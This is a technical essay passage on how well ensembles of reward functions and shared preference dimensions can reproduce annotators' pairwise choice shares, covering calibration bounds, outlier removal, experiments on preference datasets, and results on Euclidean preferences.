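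Psychologists also apply the test to one person's repeated choices, treating the person as a mixture of rankings over time. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* describes such a test in people with frontal lobe damage, with 15 choices on each of ten pairs. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, reanalysed the choices of 26 people and found four whose most frequent choices were intransitive even though a mixture of rankings could explain their shares.

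Language models' choices have fallen outside the polytope far more often than those of people who faced the same gambles in earlier studies. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) asked 20 open-weight models to choose between gambles, and produced 30 tables of choice probabilities for each model, with five gambles per table. At the lowest temperature setting, which makes a model's choices least random, an average of 25 of the 30 tables lay in the polytope. For Gemma 3 27B, only five or six did. The average rose to 28 at the highest temperature, but this doesn't show better judgment, because more randomness moves every share towards 50%, the centre of the polytope. When 12 of the models also saw their ten most recent choices, their average fell from 26 to 17.

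In a test covering both pairs and larger menus, Chang and colleagues also found that no mixture of rankings explains the choices of DeepSeek V4 Flash or GPT-6 Luna. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports intransitive preferences beyond sampling noise in every combination of model and dataset it examined, but it tested them against a single scale with random noise. A table can fail that test and still lie inside the polytope, as the three-annotator cycle does.

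These results matter for preference data from language-model judges, because it may be impossible for any ensemble of reward functions to reproduce their shares exactly. For human annotators, the evidence from snacks and images is encouraging but indirect. Many preference datasets can't test whether an exact ensemble exists, because the triangle condition compares three responses and these datasets have only two per prompt.

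## Reproducing the shares approximately with a small ensemble

Reproducing every share among 100 responses exactly can take 4,951 reward functions. But 25 are enough if an error of ten percentage points on a typical pair is acceptable. That figure holds for any number of people, prompts and responses, provided each person is consistent.

### Measuring the error

Halpern and colleagues (2025) score an ensemble by its mean squared error:

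error = average of (ensemble's share for a over b − annotators' share for a over b)²

The average covers the prompts the language model is expected to receive and pairs of responses drawn from the model before fine-tuning. An ensemble is "ε-pairwise calibrated" if this error is at most ε.

For the five annotators in the first section, every majority is 60%. The single ranking a-b-c picks all three winners but gives them shares of 100%, so its squared error is 0.4² = 0.16. An ensemble with equal weight on a-b-c and its reverse has shares of 50% and a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01. The square roots of these errors are 40 and 10 percentage points. The second ensemble is much better by this measure, although it ties on every pair and so picks no winners.

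Pairs count toward the error in proportion to how often the model produces them, so an answer the model rarely gives has little effect, even if people feel strongly about it.

### Polling the annotators

The bound of 25 comes from treating the ensemble as an opinion poll. Suppose a reward function could copy any annotator's preferences. Draw k annotators at random, allowing repeats, and give each one's reward function a weight of 1/k. On a pair where a share p of the population prefers a, each draw prefers a with probability p. The ensemble's share is then the result of a poll of k people, and its expected squared error is

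p(1 − p)/k ≤ 1/(4k)

The two sides are equal when p is one half. The bound holds on every pair, so it also holds on average over pairs. Some draw must do at least as well as the average draw, so some ensemble of k reward functions has a mean squared error of at most 1/(4k). With k = 25, this bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of ten percentage points.

The number of reward functions needed doesn't depend on the size of the population, for the same reason that a national poll needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one. It doesn't depend on the number of prompts either, because each copied annotator has a preference on all of them. But halving the error takes four times as many reward functions. An error of five percentage points takes 100 reward functions, and an error of one point takes 2,500.

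Fewer reward functions are enough when people mostly agree. If every pair split 90 to 10, nine would bring the error down to ten percentage points. Fewer are also needed when the population is small and no annotator is drawn twice. In a population of 100 annotators, 21 are then enough.

A random sample of people's complete rankings also approximately preserves the share who would answer yes to any yes-or-no question about their ranking, such as whether they like b best, by the same calculation. An ensemble fitted only to pairwise shares has no such guarantee.

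The proof shows that a good ensemble exists, but a developer usually can't build one this way. Each annotator judges only a small part of the data, which is rarely enough to train a reward function that reproduces that person's judgments.

### A guarantee for every pair at once

An average error of ten points allows some pairs to be off by much more. Keeping every pair within a maximum error e takes a larger sample. By a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding, a poll of k people misses the true share by more than e with a probability of at most 2 × exp(−2ke²). With M pairs, the chance that at least one of them misses is at most M times that. If the product is below 1, some sample gets every pair right to within e, which happens when

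k > ln(2M) / (2e²)

Alon used the same kind of argument to turn a large mixture of rankings into a limited number of voters. For eight responses, which form 28 pairs, the formula gives 202 reward functions at a maximum error of ten percentage points.

| Error allowed | Average over all pairs | Every one of 28 pairs | Every one of a million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 7 | 51 | 182 |
| 10 points | 25 | 202 | 726 |
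| 5 points | 100 | 806 | 2,902 |

The numbers in the last two columns grow only with the logarithm of the number of pairs, but they are far above the true minimum when there are few pairs. An exact match on eight responses never takes more than 29 reward functions, so an approximate match doesn't need 202. At a maximum error of ten points, the sampling bound is smaller than the bound for exact matching only above about 320 pairs.

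A set of k equally weighted rankings cannot always come within 1/k of every share, even though that only requires rounding each share up or down to a multiple of 1/k. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that for any k of at least 2, and any population of at least k + 2 people, the people can have rankings for which no k output rankings come this close.

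In their simplest counterexample, two rankings must represent four annotators. If all four annotators agree on a pair, both rankings must agree with them, and if the annotators split two to two, the rankings must split one to one. The 24 responses form four rings of six, with odd-numbered and even-numbered responses alternating around each ring.

- All four annotators prefer each even response to the next odd response in its ring.
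- Two of the four prefer each odd response to the next even one.
- All four prefer every even response in a ring to every odd response in the next ring, and the fourth ring leads back to the first.

If the first output ranking put some odd response above the next even one in each of the four rings, these choices and the unanimous preferences between rings would form a cycle, which no ranking can contain. So in at least one ring, the first ranking must put each even response above the odd one just before it. To balance this, the second ranking must put each of that ring's odd responses above the next even one. But these three preferences form a cycle with the ring's three unanimous preferences, so no second ranking can satisfy all six.

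Such failures may be uncommon at small sizes. An exhaustive search found that two rankings can always represent four annotators in this sense when there are up to seven responses. Halpern, Liu and colleagues also prove that rounding always works for some structured populations. In one kind, the annotators can be lined up so that, for every pair of responses, those who prefer one response are all at one end and those who prefer the other are all at the opposite end. The line might run, for example, from people who like the shortest answers to people who like the longest.

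A few reward functions are enough to approximate the shares in such a population. If we divide the line into k equal segments and use the reward function of the person in the middle of each, the ensemble's share is within 1/(2k) of the true share on every pair. Five real annotators therefore keep the error to at most ten percentage points.

### Close majorities can flip cheaply

The number of reward functions needed to pick every winner grows with the number of responses, m, in the worst case like m/log m. An average error of ten points requires only 25 reward functions, regardless of the number of responses. These results are compatible because the patterns that are hardest to reproduce consist largely of narrow majorities, and getting a narrow majority wrong adds little to the squared error.

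Five equally weighted reward functions can't reproduce the Paley tournament on 43 responses. In this tournament, majorities can reach at most 60.1% on every pair at once. An ensemble of two reward functions, one with any ranking and the other with the reverse, predicts 50% on every pair. For a population with 60.1% majorities, that prediction is off by only 10.1 points on each pair, even though the ensemble contains no information about anyone's preferences.

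The same ensemble is even more accurate on most larger patterns, because their majorities must be narrower on average. Its error approaches zero as the number of responses grows.

An ensemble can have a low calibration error and still get the winners of close contests wrong. If it gives 48% where the truth is 52%, it reverses the majority, but the squared error is only 0.0016. A random sample of 25 annotators has the wrong majority 42% of the time on a pair that splits 52 to 48, but only about 2% of the time on a pair that splits 70 to 30. A developer who needs the winner of every close comparison should use majority verdicts as the target, while one who wants to convey how divided people are may not mind the reversals.

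### One pair per prompt

When every prompt has only two responses, a simple rule matches the shares much more closely than a poll does. The ensemble has k equally weighted members, numbered from 1 to k. Member j prefers the first response listed if the share of annotators who prefer it exceeds (j − 1/2)/k, and otherwise prefers the second.

With five members, the thresholds are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If 63% of annotators prefer the first response, members 1, 2 and 3 score it higher, and the ensemble's share is 60%. With k members, the thresholds are 1/k apart, so the ensemble's share is never off by more than 1/(2k). For five members, that is at most ten percentage points on every pair, even if there are a million prompts. The squared error is at most 1/(4k²), compared with 1/(4k) for the poll.

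Like the seven unequally weighted functions that match every whole-percentage split exactly, these members don't need to resemble any actual person. Suppose half of a population always prefers the longer response and the other half always prefers the shorter one. Every pair splits evenly, so members 1 and 2 give the higher score to whichever response comes first in the data, and members 3, 4 and 5 give it to the other. The ensemble is off by only ten percentage points on every pair, but none of its members scores responses by length, the only thing these people disagree about.

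The rule also can't make predictions for a new prompt, because it needs the annotators' share before it can rank the responses. A close fit to the training data is therefore weak evidence that a few reward functions capture a population's views, and error on held-out prompts is a better test.

### Removing outliers

To identify members whose views almost everyone rejects, Halpern and colleagues use a disagreement score, the probability that a reward function and a randomly chosen annotator disagree on a randomly chosen pair. In a divided population, even the best single reward function has a high score, so they define outliers relative to that best score. For an ensemble with error ε and a chosen number β of at least 2, an outlier is a member whose score exceeds

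β × (best possible score) + (β + 1)√ε

The theorem shows that such outliers have a total weight of at most 1/(β − 1), and that removing them raises the root-mean-square error by at most the same amount.

The proof compares each member with the best single reward function. The weighted average of the members' distances from that function equals the function's distance from the ensemble's shares. Members many times further away than the average can therefore have only a small part of the total weight. The √ε term allows for the gap between the ensemble's shares and the annotators' shares.

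A developer can find the members to remove without further data. They rank the members by how far each one's choices are from the ensemble's own shares, remove the furthest ones up to a total weight of 1/(β − 1), and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one.

Suppose an ensemble is perfectly calibrated and the best single reward function disagrees with a random annotator 5% of the time. With β = 11, outliers are members that disagree more than 55% of the time. They have at most 10% of the weight, and removing them changes each share by at most 10 percentage points.

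The theorem is much weaker when people disagree a lot, which is when an ensemble is most useful. In MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses, the larger side averages 63% of the annotators, so every reward function has a disagreement score of at least 37%. Scores can't exceed 100%, so a member can count as an outlier only if β is below about 2.7. At that value, the theorem's upper limit on the outliers' total weight is still 59%. Even with an average majority of 84%, this limit can't go below 19%.

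### From a sample to the population

A developer sees only a few annotators' votes on each pair, so the observed share estimates the population's share, p, from a small sample. With n annotators per pair, the expected squared error of this estimate is p(1 − p)/n. If four people judge each pair and the population is evenly split, that is 0.0625, so even a perfectly calibrated ensemble would appear to have a root-mean-square error of 25 percentage points.

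Training is still possible despite this noise. Halpern and colleagues prove that the noise adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected error, so the ensemble with the lowest expected error on the observed votes is also the best one for the population. But the noise makes the reported errors hard to interpret, because part of each error comes from the small number of votes and no ensemble can remove it.

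Their generalisation theorem limits how far an ensemble's error on a dataset can be from its expected error on new data of the same kind. The limit depends on the number of pairs, the number of members k, and the flexibility of the reward functions, measured by their VC dimension. This is the largest number of pairs on which the reward functions can produce every possible combination of choices. The amount of data required grows slightly faster than k times the VC dimension.

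However, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for current datasets. Suppose each reward function is a weighted sum of 4,096 features, the number that Llama-3-8B produces for each word it processes. Its VC dimension is then at most 4,096. Squared errors can't exceed 1, so the theorem's limit on the difference between the two errors is informative only when it is below 1. With eight members, that takes about 39 million pairs. The largest dataset in the paper's experiments has 263,256. According to the paper's appendix, those experiments also adjusted the whole network, not just the final weighted sum, which makes the reward functions even more flexible.

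### Training one reward function at a time

Fitting all the reward functions and their weights together would be impractical, and even finding an exact ensemble from known shares is NP-hard. Halpern and colleagues instead use a heuristic called forward stagewise additive modeling, which adds one reward function at a time:

1. Take a language model that has already learned from example answers, and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score.
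2. Train the first reward function so that its Bradley–Terry probability for a over b is close to the share of annotators who prefer a. The probability serves here as a smooth substitute for an all-or-nothing vote, which gradual training can't handle.
3. For each pair, compute the residual, which is the annotators' share minus the ensemble's share.
4. Starting again from the original language model, train a new reward function whose smooth vote is close to the residual. Keep the earlier reward functions fixed.
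5. Add the new reward function to the ensemble and choose all the weights again to minimise the squared error on the training data.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the ensemble has the planned size or the error on separate validation data stops falling.

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a to b on every pair, and the first reward function always scores a higher. The ensemble's share for a is then 100%, so the residual is −0.3. A smooth vote can't be negative, so the closest the new reward function can get is zero, which means it scores b higher. Step 5 then gives the two functions weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which match the shares exactly.

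The published formula's result depends on which response is listed first. If the data list b first, the annotators' share for b is 30%, the ensemble's is zero, and the residual is +0.3. A new reward function that gives b a smooth vote of 0.3 still prefers a, so it contributes nothing. Training on each pair in both orders would avoid this. The best compromise in this example would then be a smooth vote of 0.2 for a, so the new function would prefer b.

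### Experiments on four datasets

Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward functions on each of four datasets, all starting from versions of Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta. They measured the calibration error on prompts not used in training.

| Dataset | Pairs | Judges per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 people | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 people | 74% |
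| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 reward models | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 people | 84% |

The first three datasets contain responses to general chatbot requests, and the last contains summaries of Reddit posts. PersonalLLM's ten "annotators" are existing reward models, not human judges, so an exact ensemble of ten is already known. Picking eight of the ten at random would give an expected squared error of at most 0.007.

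The best possible deterministic reward function gives the majority's choice a share of 100% on every pair. If the minority's share on a pair is q, this function's squared error there is q², so no single deterministic reward function can have an average squared error below the average of q². On all four datasets, ensembles of two to four reward functions had a lower error than this. The gains tapered off at around six reward functions.

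To check that the ensemble members differed, the researchers used each one to rank 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts. The rankings were clearly distinct, though more alike for Reddit TL;DR than for the other datasets. The differences in the published examples are mild. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, the top-ranked responses from five reward functions were all cautious and differed mainly in emphasis and length. For a question about the most difficult sport, the first and fifth reward functions appear to have ranked the same response highest. The examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how often the members disagree about anything important.

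### Is the floor a demanding test?

The comparison puts the ensembles at a disadvantage in one respect, because the floor assumes a reward function that agrees with the majority on every held-out pair. No trained model could do that, since some of those majorities arose by chance among a few annotators.

But an ensemble can beat the floor without learning anything. For example, two equally weighted reward functions with opposite rankings predict 50% on every pair. If the majority's share is p, the ensemble's squared error is (p − 1/2)² and the deterministic function's is (1 − p)². The ensemble's error minus the deterministic function's is p − 3/4, so over a dataset the ensemble beats the floor whenever the average majority share is below 75%.

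By this calculation, it beats the floor by about 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2, but falls short by about 0.01 on PersonalLLM and 0.09 on Reddit TL;DR. (The averages are for whole datasets, so the figures for held-out prompts may differ slightly.) The results on PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR are thus better evidence that the ensembles learned something about people's or models' preferences than the result on MultiPref, where being less certain is enough to beat the floor.

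Work on a different task also suggests that much of the benefit can come from less confident predictions. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) examines a classifier that rates the severity of cyberbullying and was trained only on the majority label for each comment. Rescaling its confidence, still using only majority labels, cut its error against the annotators' actual split from 0.294 to 0.182. That closed about half the gap to 0.069, the error even a perfect model would have because only five people labelled each comment.

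A single reward function that outputs probabilities is therefore a stronger baseline than the deterministic floor. The Bradley–Terry formula supplies such probabilities, and a developer can train the reward function on the shares instead of the majority labels. With one pair per prompt, it can match any share between 0 and 100%. The first stage of the training procedure produces a reward function of this kind, but the evaluation counts its output as an all-or-nothing vote. Halpern and colleagues don't report how well it would do if the evaluation used its probabilities directly.

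In practice, such models may not be very good at recognising disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes tests of Bradley–Terry reward models, also based on Llama-3-8B, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The tests measured how often a model's score gap was smaller on a pair that sharply divided the annotators than on one that didn't, so guessing would give 50%. Models trained on every annotator's vote scored 44% on MultiPref and 49% on HelpSteer2. Reward models that predicted both an average score and a variance for each response reached 62% and 58%, and were slightly better at predicting which response people chose. The tests didn't measure how close a model's probabilities are to the shares, so they don't establish that an ensemble would have a lower calibration error.

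The variance helps because a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by giving two responses similar scores, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) points out. Suppose half the population prefers response *a* to both *c* and *d*, the other half prefers both to *a*, and 95% prefer *c* to *d*. A Bradley–Terry model can match the two even splits only by giving all three responses the same score, but then it predicts that just 50% prefer *c* to *d*. A model with variances can represent this case by giving *a* an average score and a very large variance. An ensemble can represent it by putting half its weight on reward functions that rank *a* first and half on ones that rank it last.

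Comparisons alone don't determine the variances, because doubling every average score and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two rough labels for each response, which record whether its quality meets a low threshold and a high one. They report that on four datasets, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and PersonalLLM, this improved both the reward models and the language models trained with them.

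Whether the deterministic comparison is fair depends on what the reward functions are for. A developer who wants to predict how people will split can use a single function with probabilities, so an ensemble should have to predict better than that function. Halpern and colleagues want to use each reward function to train a separate language model, which nearly always gives the higher-scoring response when the drift penalty is weak. A single function then produces one dominant answer even if its probabilities were close to 50%, while an ensemble still offers several answers.

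## Using shared dimensions instead of separate reward functions

Reproducing each annotator's own ranking is the most demanding of the four targets. If 1,000 annotators have 1,000 different rankings, an ensemble needs 1,000 reward functions to reproduce them all, but a shared basis may need far fewer.

### Ideal points and linear weights

In the ideal-point model, every response and every person has a position in d-dimensional space, and people prefer the response nearer to them. If the two dimensions are length and technical detail, one person's ideal might be 200 words with little jargon, and an answer can miss it by being too long or too short. The Euclidean dimension of a set of rankings is the smallest d for which such a map exists. (It counts coordinates, unlike the dimension of a partial order, which counts rankings.)

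The linear model uses the shared basis from the first section. Person u's reward for response y to prompt x is w_u · R(x,y), the sum of the d shared scores in R(x,y), each multiplied by that person's weight for it. If one of the scores is length, a person with a positive weight on it always prefers the longer of two responses whose other scores are equal.

The two models are closely related. For a person at position p and a response at position z, the squared distance with its sign reversed is

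−|p − z|² = 2p·z − |z|² − |p|²

The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect the person's ranking. The rest is a linear combination of d + 1 functions, which are the d coordinates of z, with personal weights 2p, and −|z|², with a weight of one for everybody. Conversely, *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, 2022) points out that an ideal point produces a linear ranking when it is far enough away, because 2p·z then outweighs |z|². Ideal points in d dimensions are therefore at least as flexible as d linear functions, and at most as flexible as d + 1.

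### One dimension rules out cycles, and two bring them back

When people and responses are placed on a line, a person prefers response a to response b if they are on a's side of the midpoint between the two. The preference between any two responses therefore changes at most once as we move along the line from person to person. If the number of people is odd, the middle person agrees with the majority on every pair, because everyone on at least one side of them shares their preference. Elkind and colleagues credit this result to Rothstein (1991). Since the majority's preferences match the middle person's ranking, they contain no cycle, and one reward function reproduces all of them.

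The same goes for two shared functions with LoRe's non-negative weights, which sum to one and so place each person on a line.

Majority preferences can form a cycle when people and responses are points in a plane and each person prefers closer responses. Bulteau and Chen (2022), in *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences*, place three responses at a = (0, 2), b = (2, −1) and c = (−2, −1), which makes all six rankings possible. A person at (2, 2) ranks them a-b-c, one at (1, −1) ranks them b-c-a, and one at (−2, 0) ranks them c-a-b. These are the rankings of the three annotators who produce the cycle in the first section.

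The earlier construction, which places all the responses on a circle, shows that two dimensions can produce every majority pattern. If the origin is the centre of the circle, |z|² is the same for every response, so two linear functions also produce the same people's rankings.

Two shared functions with signed weights can therefore match the majority verdicts on any 100 responses, while the worst pattern of that size requires an ensemble of at least 11 equally weighted members. This moves the complexity into the personal weights, because the construction can need 9,900 people, each with their own weights.

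### How many dimensions are always enough

Matching each person's own ranking can take more than two dimensions. In *Euclidean preferences*, Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004) proved that d = min(n, m − 1) dimensions are enough to represent any set of rankings, where n is the number of people, counting those with identical rankings once, and m is the number of responses.

The first half of the theorem assigns each person an axis. Each response's coordinate on that axis is the negative of its rank for that person, and the person is placed far along the positive side. *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms* (Zeitlin and Coupette, 2025) gives an example with two people and five responses. Person 1 ranks the responses a-b-c-d-e and is at (10, 0), and person 2 ranks them b-d-e-a-c and is at (0, 10).

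| Response | Position | Squared distance from person 1 | Squared distance from person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (−1, −4) | 137 | 197 |
| b | (−2, −1) | 145 | 125 |
| c | (−3, −5) | 194 | 234 |
| d | (−4, −2) | 200 | 160 |
| e | (−5, −3) | 234 | 194 |

Sorting the responses by their distance from each person recovers both rankings, because differences along the other axis have little effect on distances from a person who is far away. At a distance of 10, dropping one rank on a person's own axis adds at least 23 to the squared distance, while the other axis can change it by at most 24. A distance of 10 therefore works for these two rankings but could fail for others. Any distance above 10.5 works for any two rankings of five responses.

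In the linear model, this half of the theorem is trivial, since each person's own reward function can serve as a basis function. This construction requires as many reward functions as an ensemble with one member per person.

The other half, m − 1, comes from placing the responses at equal distances from one another, which takes a triangle for three responses, a tetrahedron for four, and m − 1 dimensions for m. Every possible ranking then has its own region around the centre. A linear basis can also represent every ranking with m − 1 functions, one for each response except the last. Each function scores its own response 1 and all the others 0, so a person's weights are their scores for those responses, with the last response fixed at zero. Seven dimensions are enough for eight responses, however many people there are, while an ensemble could need as many as 40,320 reward functions.

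For rankings without ties, the theorem sometimes gives one more dimension than necessary. It gives three dimensions for three people, but Bulteau and Chen showed by computer that two are enough for any three rankings of up to seven responses, finding a two-dimensional map for each of 12,693,241 cases.

Eight responses are too many, because of a pattern that Bogomolnaia and Laslier found. In this pattern, one response is z, and each of the other seven stands for a different group of one, two, or all three people. Each person ranks a response above z exactly when they belong to its group.

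Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues (2025), in *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences*, use this pattern as a quick test for data that can't fit a plane. If each person is the center of a circle that passes through z, the responses inside the circle are the ones that person prefers to z. Three circles through a common point divide the plane into at most seven regions, one of which lies outside all three circles. The seven responses each need a separate region inside at least one circle, but there are at most six.

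Zeitlin and Coupette extend the guarantee of min(n, m − 1) dimensions from ordinary distance to every p-norm. A p-norm adds up the p-th powers of the differences between coordinates and takes the p-th root. Ordinary distance has p = 2. Manhattan distance, the length of a walk along a grid of streets, has p = 1, and earlier work had covered that case. The rank construction works for any p above 1, but it has to place people further away as p approaches 1. It fails at p = 1 because the other axes matter just as much from far away as from close by. For other norms, Zeitlin and Coupette have a proof only for two people in a plane, and they conjecture the rest.

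The choice of distance affects which rankings can appear together in fewer dimensions. *Euclidean preferences in the plane under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms* (Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová, 2022) shows that a plane can represent at most 19 of the 24 possible rankings of four responses under Manhattan distance, and at most 18 under ordinary distance. But under Manhattan distance, at most four responses in the plane can be anyone's last choice, no matter how many responses there are, while ordinary distance has no such limit.

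### Rotated rankings need almost one dimension each

The three-annotator cycle has a larger version for any number of people. Here it is for four:

| | Person A | Person B | Person C | Person D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | c | d |
| | b | c | d | a |
| | c | d | a | b |
| Worst | d | a | b | c |

Bogomolnaia and Laslier proved that k rotated rankings of k responses don't fit in k − 2 dimensions. *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* (Peters, 2016) gives the Euclidean dimension of these rankings as exactly k − 1, so the four people above need three dimensions.

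The reason is easiest to see if we try to place them in a plane. Everyone except B prefers a to b, everyone except C prefers b to c, everyone except D prefers c to d, and everyone except A prefers d to a.

Any four points in a plane can be split into two groups that overlap. Either the points form a quadrilateral, whose diagonals cross, or one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. (If they are all on one line, two segments between them overlap.) If everyone in one group prefers a to b, so would a hypothetical person located where the groups overlap, because the people who prefer a are all on one side of a straight line. The dissenter on each verdict belongs to only one group, so the other group is unanimous and this person agrees with it. They would therefore prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to a, which no position on a map can produce.

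By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split this way, so the argument works for any number of rotated rankings. It also works for the linear model, with a person's weights in place of their position.

On these rankings, a linear basis with signed weights needs k − 1 functions, one fewer than an ensemble. LoRe's weights must sum to one, so only d − 1 of the d weights are free, and the k rotated rankings need k basis functions, as many as an ensemble.

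### What d dimensions have room for

If eight responses have fixed positions on a line and each person prefers responses closer to their own position, people can have 29 different rankings. The 28 pairs of responses have 28 midpoints, which divide the line into 29 intervals with one ranking each.

In a plane, each pair of responses has a straight boundary, along which people are equally far from both. In general, 28 lines can divide a plane into up to 1 + 28 + 378 = 407 regions. But the three boundaries between any three responses all meet at one point, the centre of the circle through the three. There are 56 sets of three responses, and each lowers the maximum by one, leaving 351 regions.

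With two linear functions, a person's two weights are a point in a plane. All 28 boundaries pass through the origin and divide the plane into 56 sectors.

For ideal points in d dimensions, the maximum is the sum of |s(m, j)| for j from m − d to m, where |s(m, j)| is the number of ways to arrange m objects in j cycles. Escoffier and colleagues credit this formula to Bennett and Hays (1960).

| Dimensions, or linear functions | Ideal points: most rankings of eight responses | Linear basis, signed weights: most rankings |
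|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 2 |
| 2 | 351 | 56 |
| 3 | 2,311 | 646 |
| 4 | 9,080 | 3,976 |
| 5 | 22,212 | 14,184 |
| 6 | 35,280 | 30,240 |
| 7 | 40,320 | 40,320 |

With LoRe's weights, matching the maximum number of rankings in an ideal-point model takes one more function than the model has dimensions. Two functions allow at most 29 rankings, and three allow at most 351.

A small basis can therefore represent many rankings. With eight responses, an ensemble would need 351 reward functions to represent all the rankings that ideal points in a plane can. But 351 is less than 1% of the 40,320 possible rankings, and representing more than half of them takes ideal points in five dimensions. The proportion shrinks rapidly as responses are added. With 100 responses, a plane can represent about 12 million rankings out of roughly 10^158.

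We also can't choose the 351 rankings freely. For four responses, the plane's 18 rankings always form one of three sets, up to relabeling the responses. None of these sets contains all four rotated rankings, although four is well below the maximum of 18.

### One set of weights for every prompt

So far we have considered only one prompt. In a dataset, each person keeps the same weights on every prompt, and the m − 1 half of the theorem no longer holds as stated.

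Suppose each prompt has two responses, so m − 1 is 1. A single linear function with signed weights allows only two sets of choices across the dataset, each the opposite of the other. With two functions, each prompt adds a boundary line through the origin of the plane of weights. Ten prompts divide the plane into 20 sectors, which allow 20 of the 1,024 possible sets of choices. If the population included people making every one of the 1,024, the basis would need ten functions.

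In general, we add up m − 1 over all the prompts, which gives 3,000 functions for 1,000 prompts with four responses each. Once the sum exceeds the number of people, the guarantee is no better than one function per person. A shared basis can be small on real data only if people's tastes on different prompts are related.

That also makes the model easy to refute. *Euclidean Revealed Preferences* (Henry and Mourifié, 2011) tests it with survey data on Americans' same-day votes for president, senator and House member. The three votes are in effect three prompts with two responses each. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but there are eight ways to cast three votes, so on any two-dimensional map at least one combination should never occur.

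The researchers took the candidates' positions from a standard two-dimensional map based on votes in Congress. For candidates who had never held office, they picked the position most favourable to the model. They also let voters differ in how much each dimension mattered to them. They still rejected the model at the 99% level using the data for 2000, 2004 and 2008, both separately and together.

The model fitted once Henry and Mourifié added a term for things that aren't on the map, such as a candidate's competence or charisma. This term had to be large, around half the average squared distance between candidates. The test is strict because it takes the map as given instead of finding the one that best fits the voters. In each year, at least three quarters of the voters chose the same party in all three races, so the model's failure doesn't mean it describes most voters badly.

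### Random populations almost never fit

Thorburn and colleagues calculated how often a population fails to fit if each person is equally likely to have any ranking. They did this by looking for rotated rankings.

Suppose ten people rank eight responses at random. Three of the responses, a, b and c, rule out a line if one person ranks them a-b-c, another b-c-a and another c-a-b. Each person has a one in six chance of giving each of these orders, so all three orders appear among the ten people 57% of the time. A separate group of three responses has the same chance, independently of the first, so at least one of the two groups rules out a line 81% of the time. The same formula with two groups of four responses shows that the rankings of 100 people fail to fit a plane at least 99.7% of the time.

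These figures are lower limits, and for small groups the true figures are much higher. For six people and eight responses, the formula guarantees only that at least 0.2% of populations don't fit a plane. *Algorithmic Recognition of 2-Euclidean Preferences* generated 10,000 random populations of each size and tried to fit each one to a plane. With eight responses, nearly all the populations of four people fit, but nearly none of the populations of six did.

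Even if a map can't represent a population's rankings exactly, it may come close. To measure how close, Thorburn and colleagues suppose that a map already holds as many different rankings as it can. They then take a new person with a random ranking and assign them the nearest ranking on the map. The error is the fraction of pairs that the two rankings order differently. When there are few dimensions compared with the number of responses, the formula gives an average error of 7% or more in some cases.

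However, the 7% is an estimate rather than a guaranteed minimum, because the proof wrongly assumes that the error is lowest when the rankings on the map are scattered at random among all possible rankings. Spacing them evenly gives a lower error. For example, the six possible rankings of three responses form a ring in which neighbours differ by one swap. Two rankings on opposite sides of the ring leave an average error of 22%, compared with 29% for two chosen at random.

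Actual maps are likely to do worse than a random scatter, because neighbouring regions have nearly identical rankings, leaving large areas of the ring, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, empty. With four responses on a line, only seven of the 24 possible rankings fit, and the average error for a random newcomer is 19%.

### Real rankings fit better than random ones

People's rankings aren't uniformly random, as Thorburn and colleagues acknowledge. If most people prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, many of the 40,320 possible rankings of eight responses will hardly ever occur, so a map doesn't need to represent them.

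Fast methods can check whether a set of rankings fits on a line, but Peters proved that the problem is NP-hard for any fixed number of dimensions greater than one. It is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Some sets of rankings fit in a plane only with coordinates whose number of digits grows exponentially with the size of the data, so no method can write those coordinates down in polynomial time.

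Most real datasets are easier to check, because a quick proof shows that they don't fit a plane. Dvořák and colleagues look for people who alone hold some preference. In a plane, if only one person prefers a to b, a straight line separates that person from everyone else, so they must be on the outer edge of the population. If two such people are also the only two who share some other preference, they must be neighbours on that edge. Each person on the edge has at most two neighbours, so data that require three don't fit a plane.

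Escoffier and colleagues tested 7,741 sets of complete rankings from PrefLib, the library of preference data that Bachmeier and colleagues used. They showed that 91.5% don't fit a plane. They found maps for about 4%, but most of those sets were so small that any rankings of that size would fit. Their method left 343 sets undecided, and Dvořák and colleagues have since reduced that number to 60.

A single unusual voter can prevent an exact fit, so Escoffier and colleagues also looked for the largest part of each population that does fit. On average, they found planes that fit at least 87% of the voters with five candidates, 58% with six, 60% with seven and 42% with eight. The true figures may be higher, since the search only tried adding rankings in order of popularity. The percentages generally fall as candidates are added, and a language model can produce far more than eight responses to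 a prompt.

The second dimension makes a large difference. Escoffier and colleagues cite an analysis of Ireland's 2002 general election that required only that a voter's support decrease on either side of their favourite, which is a looser condition than distance on a map. In the constituency of Dublin West, the best single axis accounted for 2.87% of the voters, and the best pair of axes for 65.7%.

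## What pairwise shares leave undetermined

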